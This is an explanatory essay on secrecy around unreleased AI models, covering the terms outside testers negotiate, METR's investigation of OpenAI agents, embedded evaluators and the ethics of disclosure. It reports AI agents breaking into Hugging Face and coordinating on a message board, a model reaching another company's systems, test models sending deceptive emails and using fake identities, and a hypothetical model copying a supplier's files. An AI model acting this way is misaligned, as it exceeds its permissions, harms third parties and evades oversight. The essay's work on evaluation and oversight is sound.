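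In July, Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering such plans but had not yet decided. 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* adds that the company wanted information to keep moving freely among staff after the listing. The more employees know, the greater the risk that their stock sales will look like insider trading. A company can respond by telling staff less or by giving them less choice about when to sell, and Anthropic chose to restrict sales.

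This is a sensible choice for a company that wants its safety researchers to know what its other teams are doing, but it has drawbacks. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, pointed out that employees lose the freedom to trade when they wish. Even among the large American companies in the S&P 100 index, only 13% require or encourage their directors and top executives to trade solely through such plans. The plans also protect only people who had no material non-public information when they made them, and a researcher who always knows about a better model than the public does may have trouble finding a day to make one. And a plan covers sales of shares, so it doesn't protect an employee who tells a friend about the model.

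Regulation FD, the SEC's fair-disclosure rule, stops a listed company from giving important news to favoured investors first. If the company intentionally gives material non-public information to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must tell the public promptly, normally within 24 hours.

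Regulation FD covers directors, executive officers, staff who handle investor or press relations, and anyone else who regularly talks to investors for the company. It does not cover most engineers and researchers. The rule does not treat an employee who leaks in breach of their duty to the company as acting on its behalf, and journalists are not among the recipients it lists. An engineer who describes an unreleased model to a reporter has therefore not broken Regulation FD, but has probably broken the NDA. A private remark from Amodei to a fund manager, however, could oblige Anthropic to make an announcement.

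Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, makes an exception for disclosures to people who have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential. The exception matters for early access because the partners who received Mythos Preview included JPMorgan Chase, which also trades shares and manages money for others. If a bank like that has agreed to confidentiality, Anthropic can show it an unreleased model without telling everyone else. Supporters of the rule say that ordinary investors would otherwise always hear last. Critics have warned since its adoption that executives would protect themselves by saying less to everybody, and an executive who is unsure whether a fact about a model is material can easily stay safe by not mentioning it.

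## What outside testers should settle before accepting access

An outside tester has no employment contract with the developer, so most limits on what they may say come from the agreement they sign before receiving the model. The best time to negotiate is before signing, because a tester who objects halfway through may have to abandon the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. A tester who can't get better terms should at least keep the right to tell readers what the terms were.

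### The developer's case for strict terms

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had used the model without permission. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg had reported that a small group from a private online forum got in through the computer system Anthropic reserves for outside contractors. The group used several methods, including the access that one member already had as a worker at one of those contractors.

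This case is the strongest argument developers have for strict terms. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because the model could help hackers, and the group could use it through someone else's access without stealing its weights. However, the contractors involved help Anthropic develop its models and are not independent evaluators. The case supports tight rules on accounts, devices and named users, but it gives a developer much less reason to control what a tester publishes.

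Testers are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (codes that let software use a model) and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

A tester can offer good security in return for more freedom to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information known to only one team. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can use it or read its output, and even among colleagues they call it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also trains its staff in standard answers to awkward questions and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

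### What is secret, and until when

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 is an early example of very strict secrecy. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test the model over six months. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. One person with early access later wrote that the NDA covered even the programme's existence, and that OpenAI had since released the testers from it. By April 2023, a month after the launch, more than a dozen testers had spoken to Murgia, many under their own names.

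A developer has a fair reason to hide a tester's access, since disclosing it would reveal that a new model exists and roughly when to expect it. But a tester who accepts this cannot consult a colleague about a strange result or explain why they have stopped commenting on the company, and outsiders cannot ask what the tests found. A reasonable compromise is to let the tester say at any time that they work with the developer, but keep the particular model secret until it is announced.

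Developers often want a clause that keeps testers' work secret until the model is released. For GPT-4 that took some months, but for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, the clause would never expire. A tester should therefore also ask for a calendar date on which secrecy ends. The developer may object that a date could force it to reveal an abandoned project, in which case the two sides can agree to keep technical details secret for longer than the test results.

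Testers should also look closely at how the agreement defines confidential information. If the definition covers a tester's own methods, the tester may be unable to run the same test on a competitor's model. Commercial partners should check whether they may warn their customers about a fault they find. Journalists and product reviewers should ask whether their embargo still holds if the news leaks first.

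### Who may change or block a report

A developer can reasonably ask to see a draft, because an outsider may misread a result or print something useful to an attacker. Testers should settle in advance whether the developer may only point out errors, or may also remove passages or stop publication. METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before the planned publication date. It told them that it was giving notice, not asking for their approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

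Other contracts give the developer far more power. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a contract, seen by Reuters, under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything a tester learns about an unreleased model is confidential, so the company could stop almost any finding from being published by refusing consent.

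Letting a company approve reports before publication also makes the published ones less valuable. Readers who know the company can block reports will wonder whether it allowed only the favourable ones, and an honest tester has no way to reassure them.

### What OpenAI showed METR and let it publish

The fullest public account of such terms is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes the agreement behind an investigation that summer as well as its findings. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done.

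The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercise itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions covered what the agents did much better than why. They left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. METR had just published its own proposal for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the proposal included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

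OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. These transcripts changed their understanding of events. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

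They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to another OpenAI model for the analysis.

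OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also cut some context on how it had trained and used the main model.

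METR's protection was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no undisclosed cuts important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is useful but does not cover everything a reader might want to know. In its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR said that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any change to the equivalent statement.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. METR thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had first agreed to, but they had no right to the later visits, without which they would have published from a much poorer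 sample. A tester should therefore settle in advance who selects the data and what happens if it is incomplete.

### The version tested and the time allowed

Developers want to keep training a model while others test it. This is reasonable when a release is close, but the test results may not apply to the final version. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to miclchen. A tester should ask for the checkpoint's exact identifier, a list of active safeguards, notice of any change, and a short retest of the final version.

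Most published access periods are short. The figures below come from miclchen's collection, and several give the length of an evaluation rather than the full time the tester had the model.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
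| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of these tests lasted nearly that long. The code is less definite about the depth of access. As Charnock and colleagues point out, it says access should be "appropriate" but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

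The agreement should cover usage limits and filters as well as dates, because both can reduce how much testing is possible in the time allowed. Testers often share a single connection with a usage cap and soon reach it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. At OpenAI, METR's allowance for its analysis rose from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. METR also struggled with filters meant to block hacking until OpenAI let it use the model without them.

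A developer loses sales while it waits for tests, and every extra week gives thieves more time to steal the model. But a tester that accepts too short a period may put its name to a weak assessment. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic reported this in the system card. Testers should make sure they are free to decline to give an assessment, and to say so themselves if the developer doesn't.

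### Serious findings and accidents

Tests can harm people who aren't involved in them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays a report by The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a security test and the model got onto the internet. Nolan also reports 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, including deceptive emails and fake identities on the software site GitHub. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

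The agreement should specify who secures the test environment, who pays for damage and who warns any victims. A developer will want to hear of a serious finding first, so that it can shut the model off or repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. Telling only the developer is sensible for the first few hours or days, but a tester who may never tell anyone else can do nothing if the developer ignores them.

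A tester should get the name of a person who can stop the test at any hour, a deadline for a proper answer to concerns, and the right to go to somebody else, such as a director or a government institute, if the company misses that deadline. The right has to be in writing, since OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 programme after he had, by his account, taken his concerns to a board member.

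### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

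The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have stopped anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but staff are less likely to speak frankly about a safety problem when a colleague is listening. The second proposal could be hard for a small organisation with few experts to follow, especially one like METR, whose staff spent three weeks testing each company's internal monitoring systems in 2026.

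Anthropic published more definite terms later in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question the redactions in public if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that the redactions must fall into categories fixed in advance. This limit is a clear improvement on the August investigation, in which OpenAI could remove anything non-public.

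Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators study a narrow subject and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and need no approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions, which evaluators may dispute publicly. METR has the highest level. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started at the lowest, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards.

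Anthropic says it requires approval of new evaluators' reports because these evaluators are still learning how its models work and building a relationship with the company. But an evaluator who hopes to be promoted has a reason to please Anthropic, which makes that decision. Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control does not yet apply at the lowest level, so a new evaluator should ask for a date or written criteria for moving up.

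Money can also compromise an evaluator. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the developer, for instance by holding no shares and receiving no funding. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

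### The US framework for access before release

Government testers depend on agreements too. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the two companies signed the first ones in August 2024, and that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a broader voluntary framework, and White House staff went through the finished text with selected companies on 4 August.

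Developers that take part in the White House's AI framework can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* expected the framework to set rules on confidentiality, non-disclosure, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk from insiders. Such rules are needed because officials could leak a model's secrets or later work for a competitor. The test used to decide which models have advanced hacking ability is classified.

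Nolan reports, citing people familiar with the process, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. One source said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are reportedly supposed to submit versions as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. Testing this late makes the results more relevant to the final product, but it leaves little time to fix any problems found and misses harm during training or internal use.

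Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean that a company's own staff might have to use its model less during the review. But "employees" could also refer to government staff, and a developer would need to know which is meant before agreeing.

The White House did not plan to publish any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that the framework was supposed to protect the public and could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had been involved. Outsiders could not learn which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they included foreign governments.

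Publishing the confidentiality rules would reveal nothing about any model. There are good reasons to keep a model's details secret and some reasons to classify a test for hacking ability, but these don't explain why the rules should be secret too. Before accepting a model under the framework, an official or partner should ask to read the framework's full text and find out whether they may share results with other agencies, Congress or an allied government.

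### Depending on the company's goodwill

A weakness of most of these arrangements is that the company can decline to offer another. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access.

METR has been unusually open about how relying on companies for access affects its work. In its report on OpenAI's agents, METR wrote that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, it had offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to drop out without publicity. It also contested few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim. METR takes no payment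 from developers for its assessments and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so money alone does not make a tester independent.

A contract can protect the work a tester has already done, though it cannot oblige the company to invite the tester back. Developers reasonably want to cut off access at once if they suspect a leak, and after the Mythos Preview case a tester can hardly refuse. The tester should insist on keeping the right to publish after losing access, and on being free to say that the work ended early. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter, which also asks for protection from retaliation.

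In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for legislation that would require testing by qualified third parties and let a government agency block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under such a law, a company could not avoid outside tests, but it might still pick a lenient tester unless someone else chose.

### Terms for a two-week evaluation

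Suppose a small non-profit agrees to test whether an unreleased model can break into a company network without human help. It has access to the model from Monday 1 March to Friday 12 March 2027. Those ten working days are half of what the European code recommends, so the tester examines only this question and gives no opinion on the model's overall safety. The developer would probably resist the third term, which sets a fixed end to secrecy, and the fifth, which limits redaction. The tester could offer stricter security in exchange.

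1. The developer provides one identified checkpoint, lists its active safeguards and supplies a second copy without the filters against hacking. It reports any change the same day, makes up lost time, and allows two further days with the final version before release.
2. Four named people use the model on approved devices, with an agreed usage limit. The tester builds a test network with no internet connection, and the developer inspects it before work begins. Each side pays for damage that its own mistakes cause.
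3. The tester keeps the model and the results secret until the developer announces the model or until 10 June 2027, whichever comes first. Training methods and unrepaired security flaws stay secret for longer. The tester's own methods and public information are never confidential.
4. The tester may say at any time that it works with the developer. Once the secrecy in term 3 ends, it may also publish the dates, the checkpoint and the limits on its access.
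5. The developer sees a draft ten working days before publication. It may correct facts and remove training methods, customer data and instructions that would help an attacker, but it may not block the report or change its conclusions. The tester marks every removal and may dispute it publicly.
6. If the model reaches an outside system, the tester stops the test and calls a named security manager immediately, and either side may warn the victim. If the developer has not dealt with a serious finding within five working days, the tester may take it to a director or a government testing institute. Nothing here limits reports that the law protects.
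7. The developer provides free use of the model and pays no fee.
8. Either side may end access immediately over a suspected security breach, or with two days' written notice for any other reason. The tester then gives up its access but keeps the records it needs for the report. Terms 3 to 6 continue to apply, and the tester may say that access ended early.

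## Deciding whether inside knowledge should be shared

Laws and contracts don't settle whether a disclosure is right. Suppose an engineer tells a friend that her company will release its next model in March, and asks him to keep it to himself. He has signed nothing, and unless he trades on the news he would probably break no law by repeating it, but posting it online would still betray her trust. A contract can also forbid a disclosure that would do good. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, a former employee who had signed could lose a fortune for criticism that was true, useful and based on public information. The financial reason to keep quiet was much stronger than the moral one.

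The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983), a standard work on secrecy, defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching someone. Bok judges this less harshly than lying. Lee's *Bok* quotes her as writing that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not", by which she means that some secrets need no defence. Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy* lists voting in a democracy among her examples of harmless secrets. A tester therefore does nothing wrong merely by staying silent about a model.

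Bok argues in *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990) that secrecy sometimes needs defending. Every society, she argues, restrains violence, deceit and betrayal, including breaking one's word. Many also restrain excessive secrecy, because it can hide the other three, and it does more harm when the people keeping the secret have power over others. A company whose unreleased model can break into computer systems has that kind of power, so it owes the public more of an explanation for its secrecy than a novelist who hides a draft.

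In *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of Bok's *Secrets*, King reports that Bok leaned towards disclosure in public life. Where governments had to keep some secrets, she wanted constant public debate about which kinds of information they should withhold. An AI company could do something similar by publishing its reasons for secrecy without the secrets. King also complained, with some justification, that many of Bok's precepts were too balanced to be much use. Kirkus Reviews quotes her as saying that secrecy "both protects and thwarts" moral choice, which is true but does not help a researcher decide whether to share what they know.

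### The case for silence

Most people with early access promised to keep quiet, and nobody forced them to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we don't have to make promises, but we must keep those we make. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarises Bok's view that a person who pledges silence gives up some freedom of action. Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, explains that some see promising as a social practice whose rules everyone should follow, while others think a broken promise directly wrongs the person who relied on it. On the first account, an outside tester who leaks breaks the rules of a practice that developers rely on when they show unreleased models to outsiders, and on the second, the tester wrongs the developer, who would not have shown them the model without the promise.

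Colleagues also rely on the promise of confidentiality. A researcher is more likely to describe an embarrassing failure at a meeting if she expects the others not to repeat it. After a leak, managers may tell fewer people about problems, and someone who would have noticed a danger may not hear about the problem. Lawyers defend strict confidentiality with a similar argument, that clients would otherwise confide in them less. Bok replied that nobody had good evidence for this prediction. There is little evidence about AI companies either, but the argument is plausible, since Anthropic has restricted its employees' share sales while trying to let them keep sharing information with each other.

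The developer also has plans and property to protect. In another passage Lee quotes, Bok defends some control over secrecy because it protects what people are, intend, do and own. She was writing about individuals, but a company can also lose years of work if one employee sends a training method to a rival.

Some true information is dangerous whoever owns it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The danger may be in details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea, because learning that something is possible may be enough for a capable team to try to copy it. Drawing attention to a published fact can also do harm, because attackers have many options and must search for the good ones. A tester who announces that a model is especially good at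 attacking water systems shortens that search.

Physicists faced this problem in 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, relying on a less accurate measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but publishing the measurement would probably have helped it.

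A leak can also speed up a race. Bostrom imagines a country that is far ahead in weapons technology but cannot keep its secrets for more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents faster, its enemy copies faster, so both end up with more destructive weapons and the gap stays the same. Leading AI companies may be in a similar position, so a researcher who reveals a method to warn people about rapid progress may accelerate it.

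The person deciding also rarely knows enough. An engineer who sees a model fail a safety test may not know that another team has fixed the fault, or that the company has already told the government about it. The problem grows with the number of people who have access. If ten people share a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one will is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. They argued that each person in such a group should be more willing to go along with the others.

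### The case for disclosure

People who may get hurt have a claim to know about the danger. When a developer and a tester agree to keep a model's faults secret, they may be bargaining over someone else's safety. Bok discusses lawyers whose client plans to sell a dangerously defective car or drug. The buyers never agreed to the lawyers' silence, and knowing that the lawyers kept quiet reluctantly would not comfort them. If a model in internal use could get into a hospital's network, the hospital is in much the same position as those buyers. If the hospital knew, it could take precautions or ask a regulator to step in.

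Ignorance also leads to worse policy. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in the late 1990s that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. He cited Amartya Sen's argument that famines do not occur in societies with a free press, because no government can ignore a famine once newspapers have exposed it. Stiglitz was writing about governments, and private companies do not owe the public an account of everything they do. His argument applies to companies most strongly when their decisions endanger the public or officials depend on them for facts.

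Insiders may also decide badly when nobody outside can check their reasoning. King reports Bok's view that secretive groups often overestimate their own importance and develop distorted judgement. Bostrom takes the dangers of knowledge very seriously, but he too warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many insiders owed most of their power to their access to classified information. People with access to an unreleased model may enjoy that position more than they admit.

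Promises of silence have limits as well. The person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Chwang argues in *On Coerced Promises* that a coerced promise creates no additional moral reason to keep it. That may apply to OpenAI's old exit agreement, though people could reasonably dispute whether its terms were coercive. It hardly applies to a tester who could have turned the work down. Deception can also weaken a promise. If a tester agreed to stay quiet because the developer said it would report serious findings itself, and the developer then conceals them, the tester has much less reason to keep the promise.

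The force of a promise is harder to judge when keeping it would be wrong. *Promising to Do Wrong* describes the "problem of wicked promises", which is whether promising to steal or kill gives someone any more reason to do it. One possible answer is that the promise never had any force, and another is that it has some but the reasons against stealing or killing outweigh it. Either way the person should not steal or kill, but the difference matters for secrets. If a promise to hide a serious danger never had any force, the person owes the developer nothing when they speak. If the danger outweighs the promise, they may still owe the developer a warning and should reveal no more than is necessary. The idea of outweighing suits early access better, because people almost always promise to keep quiet about a large number of mostly harmless facts, and may later find a dangerous one among them.

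Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, denies that employees face a real conflict. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he argues that a company is not the kind of thing a person can owe loyalty to. But an employee who owes the company no loyalty may still have made a promise to a manager, and a leak can hurt colleagues as well as the company.

### Conjecture's information-hazard policy

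Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The company expected its safety research to find ways of making models more capable, and it wanted to stop these from spreading. The policy does not cover facts that would only embarrass the company.

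Staff label each project secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, and those people may discuss it only with one another, except for facts they have agreed in writing to share more widely. Staff may share private information with particular groups, such as another safety organisation, but may not publish it. They may tell anyone about a public project, though they should still use discretion. A coordinator, at that time the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project and helps to settle doubtful cases.

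Conjecture's main reason for these classes is that "trust does not scale". If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that they all do is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, this is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%. For five people who are each 95% reliable, it is 77%. A company might therefore limit access even if it trusts its staff. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure *p* and one careless person may make others careless.

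Under the rules, it is much easier to keep a project secret than to make it public. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator must give a good reason to refuse. Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before private information can become public. Conjecture defends this caution by arguing that leaks can't be undone and that it is usually unclear in advance which ones would be really bad. Requiring everyone to agree is a good defence against the unilateralist's curse, but it also lets one stubborn person block the publication of something outsiders need.

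Conjecture admits that secrecy takes an emotional toll on staff and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered making sure nobody worked only on secret projects, and letting staff have a trusted friend who would know a project's outline but not its details. It also warns staff against confiding in a romantic partner, because all their colleagues would have to trust that partner too. Conjecture fires anyone who intentionally breaks the policy, including senior leaders, but treats honest mistakes more gently and encourages people to report them quickly.

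These rules are better suited to keeping a dangerous training method secret than to handling a danger that outsiders need to know about. They do not specify when one member of a project may warn outsiders against the wishes of the rest. The coordinator, who is the chief executive, decides whether a leak was intentional unless he is the suspect, so he would normally judge a person who had exposed one of the company's own secrets. A company that adopted the policy would need to add an exception for serious safety failures.

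### Five questions to ask before sharing

The arguments on both sides suggest five questions.

1. What did the person promise? A specific promise, made freely in return for access, counts for more than a broad clause in a standard contract. It matters less if the developer has broken its side of the agreement.
2. Who would disclosure harm? The answer may include colleagues, the developer, and members of the public whom attackers could target. Damage to a company's reputation counts for little if the company did not deserve the reputation.
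3. Who would silence harm? The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* gives four criteria for a threat that might justify breaking a confidence, asking whether it is credible, clear, serious and imminent.
4. Who could act on the information? Attackers and rivals count here as well as people who could prevent harm.
5. Would a narrower audience do? A person can limit the number of people they tell, the amount of detail, or both.

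Imminence is the least suitable of the four criteria for AI. It works for a doctor whose patient threatens to kill someone tonight, but a fault in a model may hurt unknown people a year later. Bok made a similar objection to the American Bar Association's 1983 model rules, which let a lawyer reveal a client's planned crime only if it was likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm. The association dropped "imminent" in 2002, and the test is now whether the harm is reasonably certain.

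Serious harm to other people can outweigh a promise, so the five answers can't simply be added up into a score. Even when the harm does outweigh the promise, the fifth question still applies, because a reason that justifies telling one official often doesn't justify telling everyone.

### A release date and a benchmark score

A release date is the easiest of the five items to judge. The promise almost certainly covers it. Disclosing it could help a rival time its own launch, or help someone win a bet or trade shares at another person's expense. Keeping it secret harms hardly anyone, except perhaps a customer about to sign a long contract for the older model. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm about neglect or abuse that threatens the public interest, and the date alone reveals neither neglect nor abuse. If the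 company planned to release the model before finishing its safety tests, the unfinished tests would be worth reporting, and the date would matter only because it showed how much time was left.

Whether to share a benchmark score is less clear. Suppose an unreleased model gets 80% on a difficult mathematics test and the best public model gets 60%. Publishing the score would show rivals that such a jump is possible, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Keeping it secret harms nobody directly, but officials and researchers may plan for weaker models than the ones that exist. Rivals could act on the score at once, but a legislator would need much more information before acting. An employee who thinks officials ought to know can ask the company to brief them privately.

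Silence therefore seems right for most scores. The case for disclosure is stronger if the score concerns something dangerous, or if the company is telling officials something the score contradicts. People who believe that public ignorance about the speed of AI progress is itself a serious danger will want to share more. Others expect a leaked score to produce mostly excitement and investment. Neither side has much evidence about how the public responds.

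### A training technique

The case for secrecy is strongest for a training technique that makes models more capable. The developer paid for it, the employee promised to protect it, and a rival could use it within weeks. Conjecture lists code, techniques and theories for faster training among its examples of dangerous information. A less obvious example on its list is telling outsiders that the company uses, or is even interested in, a published technique. News that serious researchers have chosen the technique would draw attention to it, even though it is already public. Sharing details with a smaller group rarely helps either, because few outsiders could use them to prevent harm.

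If a company finds a reliable way to stop its models from deceiving people and keeps it secret, other companies' users face a risk that could have been avoided. An employee who knows about such a safety method should press the company to publish it, but would need a very strong reason to publish it without permission, because safety methods can also reveal how to build better models. If a new technique instead creates a danger, for example by making a model's reasoning impossible to monitor, an evaluator or regulator may need to know that the monitoring no longer works. The employee can usually explain this without describing the technique.

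### A dangerous capability

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can discover unknown flaws in a common operating system and write working attacks. Staying silent could leave millions of computers open to anyone who finds the same flaws or steals the model, but a public description could help attackers before anyone has repaired the software. The engineers who maintain the operating system are best able to act, so security researchers have a well-established practice of telling them privately and publishing the details once a repair is ready or after a fixed period, often 90 days.

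Setting a deadline for publishing the details, as security researchers do with software flaws, would make little sense for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software update that could protect the world's population. If a model can fill in a missing step in making a dangerous virus, a few government specialists may need to know which step, but almost nobody else does.

The public may have good reason to know that a model has a dangerous ability, even if it should not know how to use that ability. People disagree about whether a general warning, such as Anthropic's about Mythos Preview, does more to prepare defenders or to interest attackers. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. He mentions Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If rumours about a model are already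 spreading, a short official statement may attract less interest than an obvious effort to stop people talking.

### An unreported safety failure

Suppose a model in internal use gets past its restrictions and copies files from a supplier's server. The developer shuts it down but tells neither the supplier nor any authority. An employee's promise of confidentiality carries the least weight here, because the developer would be using it to keep the supplier from learning that it was harmed. Disclosure would mainly hurt the developer's reputation, but explaining how the model got past its restrictions could help an attacker, so that part should stay private. The supplier can't check for damage if it isn't told, and other companies with similar safeguards may have the same weakness.

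Somebody outside the team responsible should know about a failure like this. The employee should first find out whether the company has already reported it, since one engineer may not have heard about a call to the supplier. If it has not, the employee could tell a director, the supplier or a regulator, who could act without the public knowing. The case for going public is stronger if those people ignore the warning or if many others are still in danger. For a much smaller failure, such as a ten-minute safety filter outage that affected nobody, an internal record is probably enough.

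### Where reasonable people still differ

Two careful people can answer all five questions in the same way and still disagree. Suppose an employee believes that a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to 100,000 deaths. The expected loss is 100 lives, the same as for a fault that will certainly kill 100 people. Someone who judges actions only by their results may see no important difference between the two faults. Someone who gives promises more weight will object that people can imagine a small chance of disaster in almost any secret. The second person is right to demand evidence for the one-in-a-thousand estimate, but if the evidence is good, the estimate is a strong reason to tell someone who could investigate.

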